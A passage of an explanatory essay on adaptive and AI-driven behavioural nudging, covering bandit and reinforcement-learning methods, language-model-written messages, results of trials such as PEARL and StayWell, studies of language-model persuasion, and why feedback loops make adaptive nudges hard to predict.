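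The formula has to let the ranking of the nudges change with the context. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) used a contextual bandit to choose between four kinds of message about exercise. Its formula predicts a person's rating of a message by adding two terms. The first is a weighted sum of the person's answers to a daily questionnaire, and the second is a number for the kind of message. The first term is the same for all four kinds, so it cancels out when the bandit compares them. As written, the formula can predict that confident people will give higher ratings, but it can't select one kind of message for them and another for hesitant people. In the example with two groups, it would learn to send everyone the planning prompt. Personalising the choice would require extra terms that combine each answer with each kind of message.

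### Counting later effects

A bandit picks the action with the best immediate reward, which is a mistake if that action makes later nudges less effective. Suppose a message adds 100 steps today but annoys the person, who then takes 40 fewer steps on each of the next four days. A bandit would send the message for the 100 steps, even though the person would take 60 fewer steps overall.

Full reinforcement learning includes those later effects by scoring each action as its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the situation it leads to, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward one day away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two days away counts γ² times as much, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the annoying message scores 100 − 124 = −24, so the system doesn't send it. With γ = 0.5, the message scores about +62, so the system sends it. With γ = 0, the system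 ignores later effects, as a bandit does.

Looking further ahead makes learning slower, because many other things affect how far someone walks over the following week. Liao and colleagues compromised by adding one number, the "dosage", which represents how many messages a person has recently received. At each decision time, the app multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent anything since the previous decision time. The dosage would approach 20 if the app sent something every time, and would halve in just under three days after the messages stopped. HeartSteps uses the dosage to estimate the future harm from another message, and favours sending one only if the expected benefit is greater. If the estimated harm is always zero, the method becomes an ordinary bandit.

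Companies also have a commercial reason to look ahead, because users who get too many push notifications may switch them off, and the company then can't send any more. In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to decide when Twitter should send notifications.

Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, describe a more ambitious algorithm for ADAPT, a trial planned to start in autumn 2026 in which about 75 cardiac rehabilitation patients will use the system for 36 weeks. The algorithm decides twice a day, except on Sundays, whether to send an activity suggestion. Its reward is a weekly questionnaire score for how people feel about being active, so it has to estimate which of the week's twelve decisions helped. A suggestion might make exercise more pleasant and raise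 the next score, but too many might make the app seem less useful, which could take another week to affect the score.

Liu and colleagues compared several versions of the algorithm on simulated patients modelled on 28 people from an earlier study. Versions with a discount factor of 0.9 per week did better than versions with 0.5, which give almost no weight to anything more than two weeks away. But the standard version with 0.9 did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time. The only version that beat random sending also divided each weekly score among the twelve decisions, using clues such as how much the person walked in the four hours after each one. Its advantage was small unless the simulated suggestions had strong effects. The algorithm can't learn much from 36 scores per person, so Liu and colleagues plan to start it with estimates from the earlier study.

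### People who tire of repeated messages

People get used to messages. In an earlier 42-day study of HeartSteps with 37 adults, suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study. Many bandit methods don't account for this, because they assume that an option's chance of success stays the same.

The language-learning app Duolingo developed an algorithm to choose its daily practice reminders, which Yancey and Settles published in 2020. According to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*, the company had previously picked reminders at random from a prewritten pool. Its engineers analysed about 200 million reminders from a 34-day period, counting a success whenever a learner completed a lesson. Some reminders suited only certain learners, such as those with long streaks of daily practice, who would probably have done a lesson anyway. The engineers therefore compared each reminder only with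 others sent to the same type of learner.

Duolingo's researchers found that the best reminder varied with the language a person was studying, and that a reminder worked better when the learner hadn't seen it before. An ordinary bandit algorithm would find the best reminder and send it day after day until it stopped working. Duolingo's algorithm instead lowers a reminder's score after sending it and lets the score recover over time, following the same forgetting curve the company uses to measure how well people remember words.

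A simple rule of this kind is: adjusted score = estimated effect − penalty × 0.5^(days since last sent / half-life). Suppose reminder A has an estimated effect of 2 points, reminder B has 1.5, the penalty is 1 point, and the half-life is 10 days. The day after the app sends A, A's adjusted score is about 1.07, so the app sends B if the learner hasn't seen it recently. After ten days without being sent, A's score is back up to 1.5. The app may send a reminder that works less well on average because the learner isn't tired of it yet.

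Instagram has since taken a similar approach to notifications. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes "soft" penalties that lower the ranking of repetitive notifications without banning them. Meta reports that Instagram now sends significantly fewer notifications a day and that people click on a larger share of them.

To set these penalties, designers need to know roughly how quickly a message recovers. *Recovering Bandits* (2019) proposes algorithms that learn a separate recovery curve for each option from the data, which is more flexible but leaves more to learn. In *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025) also allow recovery to differ between people. Their algorithm, ROGUE-TS, keeps a number for each pairing of person and nudge, and updates it both when the person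 receives the nudge and when they don't. It then applies Thompson sampling to the resulting estimates. The designers still have to supply the equations for tiring and recovery, perhaps from a pilot study, and the algorithm could make poor choices if those equations are wrong.

ROGUE-TS also sets a minimum and a maximum probability for choosing each nudge, to balance helping the current participants with learning something that applies to other people. If the algorithm stops showing a nudge after a few bad days, it may spare those participants an ineffective nudge, but researchers will have too little data to measure the nudge's average effect. It might also miss a nudge that would have worked again after a break. In tests based on data from two earlier trials, one on physical activity and the other on bipolar disorder, ROGUE-TS lost less reward than existing methods, and the probability limits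 added little to the loss.

### When a language model writes the nudge

A bandit with four templates can choose which one to send, but it can't tailor the text to the person's day. A language model can write a message about an exam or a sore knee. It can also choose the kind of message, so it is unclear whether a separate bandit is still useful.

Song and colleagues compared both arrangements. For 28 days, an app asked participants about their mood, stress and confidence, had them write a few words about their situation, and sent a message encouraging physical activity. Each message used one of four techniques: prompting participants to monitor their own activity, describing the benefits of exercise, describing the costs of inactivity, or comparing participants with others. Every day the app randomly picked one of five designs to produce the message.

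| Design | What chooses the technique? | What provides the text? | What does the design learn from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | Psychologists' templates | Nothing |
| Bandit | Thompson sampling | Psychologists' templates | All participants' ratings |
| Language model | The model | The model | Nothing, because it starts afresh each day |
| Language model with history | The model | The model | The person's recent messages and ratings, which are in the prompt |
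| Bandit plus language model | Thompson sampling | The model | All participants' ratings, which update only the bandit |

The reward was each person's rating of how helpful the message was, from 1 to 5, not how far they walked. Someone who took part on all 28 days would rate each of the five designs only five or six times. That is too few ratings for a bandit to learn about one person, so each bandit pooled the ratings of all 54 active participants.

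*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language models relied heavily on a single technique when they were free to choose, whereas the bandits kept trying all four. Participants rated the language models' messages as more helpful than the templates, and adding a bandit didn't raise the ratings further. The bandit's formula couldn't match techniques to people, so such matching might still help. The models' reliance on one technique suggests that a language model won't explore on its own. It can choose a technique that sounds suitable every time and never collect the evidence that another would have worked better.

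Combining a bandit with a language model creates another difficulty, because the same prompt can produce a different message each time, whereas the text of a template is known in advance. *Generator-Mediated Bandits* (Brooks, Durham and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the bandit's action, which is the prompt, from the treatment, which is the text the person receives. Its method, GAMBITTS, converts each text into a short list of numbers that describe it, then separately estimates what kind of text each prompt produces and how people respond to each kind.

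Suppose people respond to 12% of warm messages and 6% of neutral ones. A prompt that produces a warm message 80% of the time has an expected response rate of 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 6% = 10.8%. A prompt that does so 30% of the time has an expected rate of 7.8%. A response to any warm message improves the estimates for both prompts, whereas an ordinary bandit would learn only about the prompt it used. The designers can also run the prompts thousands of times in advance to see what they produce, without sending anything to users.

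In simulations, GAMBITTS learned faster than standard bandits, but it depends on a short description of the text. If warmth matters to people and the description records only length, the method loses much of its advantage.

An adaptive system can also use a language model instead of a bandit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one in a field trial with university students in Beijing, reported in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*. A language-model agent wrote weekly messages about saving electricity and hot water. It first summarised the student's recent use and compared it with similar students' use. It then updated a profile of the student, which included earlier suggestions and any comments on them. Next, it looked for suitable advice in a library built from 3,219 public documents, added its own ideas, and selected suggestions by how feasible,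 relevant and effective they seemed. Finally, it described each suggestion in an everyday situation, such as a shower routine, and translated the likely savings into familiar terms. A researcher checked every personalised suggestion for safety before it was sent.

The Beijing agent adapts because its profile of each student grows, while its instructions stay the same. This works from the first week, without the many trials a bandit needs. But the agent doesn't assign suggestions at random or keep a running estimate of how well each one works. If a student uses less electricity after a suggestion about the heater, the agent can take this into account the next week, but it has no comparison to show whether the suggestion caused the drop.

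*Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a design that divides the work between more components. The system collects signals such as clicks and hesitation times, and language models use these to estimate how attentive a person is, whether they are thinking quickly or carefully, and how ready they are to change. One component then selects a strategy, another writes the nudge, and a separate module checks every nudge against ethical and legal rules before the person sees it. The researchers tested a small version for home energy use with 15 people.

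One of the 13 software architects who reviewed the design worried about the supplier updating the language model. The new version might classify the same person differently and so change the nudges, even though neither the person nor the operator had changed anything. An update could also affect a system that uses a bandit to choose prompts, because the bandit's estimates would be based on responses to text the old model wrote.

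## Do adaptive nudges change behaviour more than fixed ones?

Adaptive nudges have done slightly better than fixed ones in some trials and no better in others. In the first month of the largest direct comparison, people who got adaptive nudges increased their walking by 238 more steps a day than people who got fixed ones. In the second month the difference was 135 steps, which could have been chance. Smaller trials have reported bigger gains, but in most of them the groups also differed in other ways, such as how many messages they received or whether they received any advice at all.

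### Google's PEARL trial

Google ran the largest comparison in 2024 with users of its Fitbit activity trackers. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, enrolled 13,463 American adults who said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day, and assigned them at random to four groups for 60 days. The control group got no nudges. The other three got one message a day in the Fitbit app, all from the same bank of 155, and differed only in how the system picked the message and the time of day:

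- In the random group, it picked both by chance.
- In the fixed group, it used a survey from the start of the trial. The survey scored six possible barriers to exercise, such as poor planning, and the system sent more messages about the barriers that affected a person most. It also favoured the time of day the person preferred. This rule never changed.
- In the learning group, a contextual bandit chose among 12 combinations of theme and time. It used the survey answers, the person's age and weight, recent step counts and ratings of earlier nudges. Its reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours compared with the person's usual level. It followed its best estimate 70% or 80% of the time and otherwise explored at random.

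The fixed group's nudges were therefore personalised too, which makes PEARL unusually informative about the benefit of adapting, as distinct from the benefit of personalising. A trial that compared the algorithm with one message for everybody couldn't have separated the two. The separation still isn't perfect, because the algorithm used more data about each person than the survey rule did.

| Comparison | Difference in daily steps, month 1 | Difference in daily steps, month 2 | Adjusted p-value, month 2 |
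|---|---|---|---|
| Learning against fixed | +238 | +135 | 0.195 |
| Learning against random | +218 | +147 | 0.195 |
| Fixed against random | −20 | +12 | 0.883 |
| Random against control | +78 | +63 | 0.602 |
| Learning against control | +296 | +210 | Not a primary comparison |
| Fixed against control | +58 | +75 | Not a primary comparison |

The first four rows, measured in month 2, were the trial's primary comparisons, which the researchers chose in advance as its main test. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the nudges had no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Testing several comparisons makes it more likely that at least one will have a low p-value by chance, so Lee and colleagues adjusted for this. None of the four was significant before or after adjustment. The learning group's two-month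 lead over the control group had an unadjusted p-value of 0.012, but it was not a primary comparison.

The two-month result doesn't show that the advantage disappeared. Based on the published standard error, the 95% interval for the learning group's two-month lead over the fixed group runs from about −25 steps to +295, so the true lead could be zero or larger than it was in the first month. The one-month lead is more certain, since its p-value of 0.002 would remain significant even after a strict correction for all twelve differences in the table. It is also unclear if the lead shrank. In a separate model of daily step counts, the learning group's lead over the control group fell by only 0.6 steps a day, which was indistinguishable from no change.

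The exclusions are a bigger worry. Lee and colleagues analysed 7,711 people, 57% of those they had enrolled. They left out people whose trackers showed that they had walked too much before the trial to qualify, which is harmless because the nudges hadn't started yet. But they also left out anyone who didn't record at least seven days of 500 steps or more in each month of the trial. If irritating messages led some people to take off their trackers, the analysis would have excluded them. About 59% of both the learning and the fixed group remained in the analysis, compared with 55% of the control group. The equal rates are reassuring for the comparison between adaptive and fixed nudges, although different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group.

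The survey-based rule was also a weak comparison, since it did no better than sending messages at random. It sent the most messages about physical opportunities to exercise, which users disliked most, partly because these messages were only useful to people with pavements or stairs nearby. Compared with the random group, the algorithm sent about 10% more messages about ability and about 7% more in the afternoon. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from learning what works for most people, not from matching messages to individuals.

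Without a control group, the nudges would have looked much more effective than they were. The control group's average rose by about 430 steps a day in the first month, perhaps because of the spring weather or because people joined when they were about to become more active. Satisfaction surveys are an even poorer guide. At the end, 37% of respondents in the learning group and 24.5% in the fixed group rated the customisation of their nudges favourably, but so did 10.8% in the control group, who had received no nudges.

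The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted the paper in August 2026. The abstract of that version (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives the same step counts and concludes that "the adaptive approach outperformed static behavioral rules". It names the two-month change as the primary outcome but omits the two-month comparisons with the fixed and random groups. The 2025 version states that the primary outcome was not statistically significant.

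### Adaptive text messages for health

A smaller and longer trial, DIAMANTE, had a more impressive headline result. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) studied 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. One group got daily text messages chosen by Thompson sampling, another got random messages from the same bank, and a control group got only a weekly mood question. Daily steps rose by an estimated 606, or 19%, in the adaptive group, compared with 59 in the random group and 136 in the control group.

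Most of that difference comes from where the groups started. In the researchers' statistical model, the adaptive group began at about 3,197 steps a day and the random group at 3,698. With the gains added, they end at about 3,803 and 3,757, only 46 steps apart. If the adaptive group started during an unusually inactive spell, some of its improvement would have happened anyway. The model also let starting levels vary from person to person but assumed that everyone in a group shared the same trend, which makes the difference in trends look more certain than it is.

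The adaptive group also got more messages. "No message" was one of the options, and the random group got no motivational message 24% of the time, compared with 9% for the adaptive group. Learning to send more messages counts as adaptation, but a fixed rule to send one every day would do the same. The researchers had also planned for 276 participants, and among the 105 they recruited online, the adaptive group's trend did not differ significantly from the others'.

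An overlapping team then tried a similar approach in a much larger trial, StayWell, and found no clear benefit. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, sent 1,121 adults daily texts for 60 days. One group got mental health tips chosen by an algorithm, another got tips chosen at random, and a third got no tips and only rated their mood. Depression scores fell by 27%, 23% and 24% respectively, and anxiety scores by 28%, 21% and 22%. Neither set of differences was statistically significant, though anxiety came close (p = 0.053).

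The design of the StayWell algorithm probably explains part of this. It learned about each person only from that person's own ratings, and it had 60 days to test 21 combinations of message type (including no message) and time of day, or fewer than three tries of each on average. PEARL's algorithm pooled data from thousands of people. The StayWell algorithm was also set to raise daily mood ratings, while the trial measured success with questionnaires about depression and anxiety. Among people with mild depression, the adaptive group improved more than the random group, but the researchers only looked for this difference after seeing the disappointing main result.

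### Advice from a language model

The largest reported gain comes from the Beijing trial, in which a language model wrote individual suggestions about electricity and hot water use. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 233 students to three groups for five weeks, and every student got a weekly report on their use. One group had to open the report as text through a link, another saw it as an image in the chat, and the third got the image along with the model's suggestions.

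| Group | Electricity saved, compared with baseline | Hot water saved, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Report as text | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Report as an image | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Image and personal suggestions | 32.4% | 14.1% |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third groups, because only the suggestions differed. The third group used 0.49 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room per day, a statistically significant difference. It also used about one litre less hot water per person, but that difference is small and could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that people lose comfort when they take shorter showers but give up little when they turn off a light.

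However, only the third group got any advice, so a printed list of standard tips might have saved just as much electricity. The trial had no group to test this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of weekly updating from the effect of richer, more practical messages. The third group's lead over the text group reached 18.3 percentage points by the second week and stayed between 17.9 and 19.3 for the rest of the trial, even though the model had more information about each student every week. These are running averages, which change slowly, but they show no sign that the later updates increased the effect.

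The results also depend on meter readings that students reported themselves. After exclusions, the analysis covered 169 students for electricity and 166 for hot water. Running the model cost about $8 per student and saved about $2 in bills, although Li and colleagues note that prices for such models have since fallen quickly.

### Does the effect wear off?

People tire of repeated messages, so a nudge that works for a month may not work for a year. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) followed people who did wall-sits and crunches to exhaustion daily for 28 days. Before each exercise, one group watched a short AI-generated video showing the participant's own face on a fitter person doing it. The other group got ordinary instructions.

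In the last week, the video group had improved since the first day by 31 percentage points more than the other group in wall-sits and 28 points more in crunches. The video group pulled ahead mostly in the first two weeks, and by the last week both groups were improving at about the same pace. In interviews, participants said they had become bored with the videos, though some had adopted the fitter version of themselves as a personal goal.

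This evidence is thin because only 15 of the 31 people who started were still taking part at the end, and 18 of the 31 had already done the exercises for a week in an earlier study. In that study, He and colleagues had also tried motivational messages in a clone of each person's voice, but these had no reliable benefit and some people found them funny or distracting. The videos were personalised but not adaptive, because each person saw the same four throughout. Participants asked for weekly changes, more feedback and goals that adjusted to their progress. An adaptive system could provide all of these, but He and colleagues did not test whether these features would make the effect last longer.

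### Choosing whom to nudge

Data about individuals can also help decide who should get a nudge at all. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) found that first nudging the people predicted to be most likely to fail without help can be worse than picking people at random.

They analysed two randomised trials at the City University of New York, covering more than 53,000 community-college students who had to renew their application for federal financial aid. Text and email reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. Athey and colleagues then used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if the university had been able to remind only half of the students. A random half would have produced half of the total benefit. Other ways of choosing the half gave very different results:

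- Reminding the students least likely to file on their own would have produced less than a third of the benefit.
- Reminding the students on whom the reminder had the largest estimated effect would have produced about 68%. These estimates came from a causal forest, a machine-learning method that compares reminded and unreminded students with similar characteristics.
- A simpler model, which gave priority to students with a middling chance of filing, would have produced about 75%.

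A reminder has a small effect, and it works best on people who are already close to acting. If it multiplies everyone's odds of filing by 1.35, a student with a 50% chance of filing rises to 57%, while one at 10% rises only to 13% and one at 90% to 92%. The simpler model assumed a pattern of this kind. It did better than the causal forest because predicting who will file is much easier than estimating how much a reminder changes each student's behaviour.

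An algorithm can therefore predict perfectly who will miss the deadline and still send the reminders to the wrong people. Businesses can make the same mistake. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Eva Ascarza, in which offers aimed at the customers most likely to leave did considerably worse than offers aimed at those most likely to respond. Only a randomised trial, or an adaptive system that explores, provides the data to distinguish people who are likely to respond from those who are merely at risk.

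Targeting was still worse than reminding everyone, which by definition produces the whole benefit. Because a text message costs almost nothing, the best policy in New York was the fixed one of texting every student. Targeting is worthwhile when a nudge is expensive, when it irritates people, or when something else would work better for the people who aren't targeted. For example, students who are very unlikely to file may need an hour with an adviser instead of another text.

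*Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment* (Knittel and Stolper, 2025) applied causal forests to a programme of repeated energy-saving nudges to predict how much electricity each household would save. The programme cut electricity use by an average of 9 kilowatt-hours a month, with predicted savings ranging from about 1 to 33. This range is wide enough to make targeting worthwhile if reaching each household costs money. But even the lowest prediction was a saving, so leaving households out would reduce the total saved.

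### Does tailoring make language models more persuasive?

Researchers have run very large experiments on whether information about a person helps a language model persuade them. Persuasion isn't quite the same as nudging, because it gives people reasons rather than rearranging their options.

In a widely cited 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 debated people online. When it had personal data, its odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than those of human debaters without such data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites this result as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive, but part of the increase may come from replacing a person with a model. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) calls the evidence on the effect of tailoring mixed, since other large studies found that tailoring added little to a strong general prompt.

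The largest of these experiments found a real but very small benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations by giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, by training models on data that also included details such as age and party, or by using a second model trained on such data to pick the most persuasive reply. On average, personalisation shifted opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be persuasive.

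A conversation also adapts in that the model responds to what the person has just written. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. Responding to people's objections may account for some of this, but conversations also take longer and contain more facts. Responding to people may still help even though personal data adds little, because one objection may give the model more useful information than someone's age and party.

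A later experiment suggests that the facts an AI supplies matter a great deal to how well it persuades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters who had practised against it. The AI shifted opinions 4.1 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited it to replies about as short and slow as a debater's, its lead fell to zero. The limited AI could still respond to each person individually, so its lead seems to have come mainly from how much information it could supply.

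Tailoring can also backfire. In the two studies of donation appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), messages tailored to a different kind of person from the recipient did worse than general appeals. Correctly tailored messages raised more than general ones in only one of the studies. Other evidence is limited, as only one study in the literature reviewed by *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation.

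### The missing comparison

None of the behavioural trials compared an adaptive system with the best single fixed nudge over a long period.

| Trial | Length | What did the comparison group get? | What else differed between the groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL, by Lee and colleagues | 60 days | Messages based on a survey | The algorithm used more data on each person |
| DIAMANTE, by Aguilera and colleagues | 24 weeks | Random messages | Number of messages and starting step counts |
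| StayWell, by Arévalo Avalos and colleagues | 60 days | Random tips | A coding error removed 97 people from the adaptive group |
| Beijing, by Li and colleagues | 5 weeks | A usage report | Only one group got advice |
| Exercise videos, by He and colleagues | 28 days | Ordinary instructions | Only one group got videos |

Random messages are easy to beat because they include the bad ones. In the earlier example of an exercise app with two nudges, picking at random would get 8.8% of users to respond, slightly fewer than sending everyone the planning prompt. An algorithm that only learned to send everyone the planning prompt would therefore beat random messages without tailoring them to individual users. The app's owner could get the same result from one ordinary trial and then stop collecting data.

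A fair test would therefore have two stages. Researchers would first try several fixed nudges and pick the best, then randomly assign new people to either that nudge or the adaptive system. For exercise, the best fixed nudge might be a daily afternoon message about ability, or a small rotation of such messages to keep people from getting bored. The second stage should last at least a year. Automatic enrolment in pensions looked far more effective in its early years than over people's whole time in a job, and an adaptive system might either keep finding new messages that work or run out of them.

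Such a trial would have to be large because the likely differences are small. In PEARL, the adaptive group's leads over the fixed group were 2% to 4% of the steps people took before the trial. Based on PEARL's standard errors, a trial would need about 5,700 analysed people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 135 steps. At PEARL's rate of exclusions, that means enrolling nearly 10,000 per group. If a better fixed nudge halved the lead, the trial would need four times as many people.

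## Why are the outcomes of adaptive nudging harder to predict?

The outcomes of adaptive nudging are harder to predict mainly because the nudges keep changing, in ways that depend on chance and on how people respond. A city that has tested a letter knows exactly what it will send next year, whereas the operator of an adaptive system may know only the system's learning rule. Total clicks or steps among an app's users may still be fairly steady, and so easier to predict, even when nobody can tell which messages the app will send most often or what other effects they will have.

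### Four things to predict

Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge requires it to change behaviour "in a predictable way", but doesn't specify what people should be able to predict. The operator of an exercise app might want to predict any of four things:

- **The target metric**, such as the average number of steps its users take.
- **The nudges**, meaning which messages the app will send, to whom and how often.
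- **The effect on one person**, such as how much further a particular user will walk.
- **The side effects**, meaning changes in anything the app doesn't measure, such as sleep, knee pain or whether people still enjoy walking.

To predict the outcome of an adaptive nudge, someone must first predict what the nudge will be, whereas a fixed nudge has already been written. The effect on one person is hard to predict with either kind. A trial of a letter gives only an average effect, and an adaptive system may predict one person's response more accurately because it has records of how that person responded to dozens of earlier messages.

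*An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* describes the outcomes of AI nudging as "myriad and unpredictable" without separating these meanings of "unpredictable". Predictability also depends on who is making the prediction. A company's software may forecast a teenager's next click quite accurately, while the teenager's parents don't know what the software will show next.

### Untested nudges and changing policies

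In the interview on Pondering AI, Ganapini argues that AI nudging adds more entropy than ordinary nudging, because nobody has tested the nudge or knows what the AI will design. Entropy here means roughly how much in a system is unknown or outside anyone's control. Ganapini proposes adding guardrails, such as a pop-up telling children that they have spent five hours on a screen. A guardrail can limit harm even if nobody foresaw how it would happen.

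The strength of this argument depends on where the nudges come from. The audit framework distinguishes AI systems that choose and order nudges designed by people from those that generate their own. Google's PEARL trial used a stock of 155 messages, so staff could read every one. But sending one a day for 60 days allows more than 10^131 different sequences, too many for any trial to test them all. If a language model writes the messages, their text is also unknown in advance.

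If the operator freezes an adaptive policy when a trial ends, the trial predicts its later effects about as well as it would for a fixed nudge such as a letter. But a policy that keeps learning may differ from the tested version within weeks. Researchers can test the whole learning process instead, but the 60-day PEARL trial doesn't show what its algorithm would send after a year.

People also tire of nudges, whether fixed or adaptive. An organisation that keeps sending the same reminder can at least track the decline in responses. When an adaptive system reacts to that decline by switching messages, a further drop could come from a change in the person, the new message or both.

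Several systems may also be acting on the same person. The audit framework includes a question for companies about how many agents can act on one target at once, because their actions may conflict. HeartSteps, for example, keeps track of its own recent messages but not those from other apps on the phone. If a games company doubles its notifications, a user may start to ignore HeartSteps as well, and nobody could tell why from the HeartSteps data.

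Personalisation also makes unexpected harm harder to detect. If a city prints the wrong deadline in a letter to a million people, someone will soon report the mistake. But a feed that shows everyone something different may harm a few people in a way that is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The audit framework therefore treats slow detection of anomalies as a risk in itself.

### How early chance steers later learning

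Suppose an app has two messages, A and B, and people are equally likely to click on either one when they see it. The app credits each message with one click to start with, then shows them in proportion to their clicks so far. The probability that the next click goes to A therefore equals A's current share of the clicks. That share is 1/2 at first. If A gets the first click, its share rises to 2/3, and if it also gets the second, to 3/4.

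The probability that A gets both of the first two clicks is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability that B gets both is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one click each. This pattern continues, so after n clicks all n + 1 possible splits are equally likely. A's share settles down in the long run, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 1.

Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, after a model in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour. Pemantle remarks in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007) that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation to understand that the limiting proportion of each colour is random.

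If the app always showed each message half the time, A's share of the first 1,000 clicks would be between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. In the urn, by contrast, there is a one-in-five chance that one of the messages has at least 90% of the clicks. The first few draws largely determine the result, according to the textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025). If A happens to get eight of the first ten clicks, it has a 97% chance of having the majority in the long run, even though nobody likes it better than B.

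The app's target metric, its click rate, is predictable because it is the same whichever message gets ahead, but the side effects may not be. Suppose message B keeps one recipient in twenty up late. With the half-and-half display, 2.5% of all messages would have this effect. In the urn model, the long-run figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5%, and no one could tell what it was from the app's click data.

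Exploration weakens the influence of early chance results, but sometimes very slowly. Pemantle describes a variant, Friedman's urn, in which each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. The shares always settle at one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. If an app picked a message at random in 10% of decisions and otherwise followed past clicks, the expected gap between A's share and one half would shrink in proportion to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of clicks. Halving the gap would take about 1,000 times as many clicks.

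Most real algorithms are more sophisticated than this. A bandit divides a message's clicks by the number of times it has shown the message, so a message doesn't score higher just because it was shown more often. If A really were better, a bandit that explored enough would usually end up showing it more. Chance has the most influence when two options are almost tied on the target metric. The choice then has little effect on that metric, but it may still have a large effect on something else.

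An experiment with real people found a similar pattern. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to and download 48 unknown songs. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split into eight "worlds", all starting from zero downloads, and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

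A song's success varied between worlds. Salganik and colleagues judged each song's quality by its popularity among participants who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Results differed more between worlds in the version of the experiment where the site listed songs in order of downloads than in the version where it arranged them at random on a grid.

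That list is a simple adaptive nudge, because its order changes with people's choices. Unlike a personalised feed, though, it showed everyone in a world the same order. People could also see the download counts, so they may have been imitating each other as well as choosing what was at the top.

In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers displayed the songs' popularity in reverse, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. However, the reversal didn't last for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered.

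### Performative prediction

A Pólya urn is a simple feedback loop, in which the system's choices produce the data for its next choices. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such loops, in which a prediction is called performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

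Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) is the distribution of people's characteristics and behaviour once that model is in use. They measure a model by its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on a data point Z, and E is the average. The parameters θ appear twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the behaviour it predicts. Retraining doesn't account for the change in behaviour, because each new model θₜ₊₁ is the one that best fits the data from D(θₜ), the behaviour that the previous model produced.

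In one of their examples, adapted here to a video app, sports fans would watch a recommended match clip 70% of the time without extra promotion. The app promotes a clip more heavily when it predicts that fans are more likely to watch it, and each percentage point of the prediction above 50% raises the true viewing rate by 0.2 points. The original model predicts 70%, which raises the true rate to 74%. After retraining, the model predicts 74%, which raises the true rate to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction and the true rate soon settle at 75%.

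Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when retraining it on the behaviour it produces would leave it unchanged. The app's predictions are now correct, but the app itself caused 5 of the 75 percentage points. Because the predictions are correct, it may look as if the app only discovered what sports fans like.

Retraining is guaranteed to settle like this only if behaviour isn't too sensitive to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it settles when ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data shift when the parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle.

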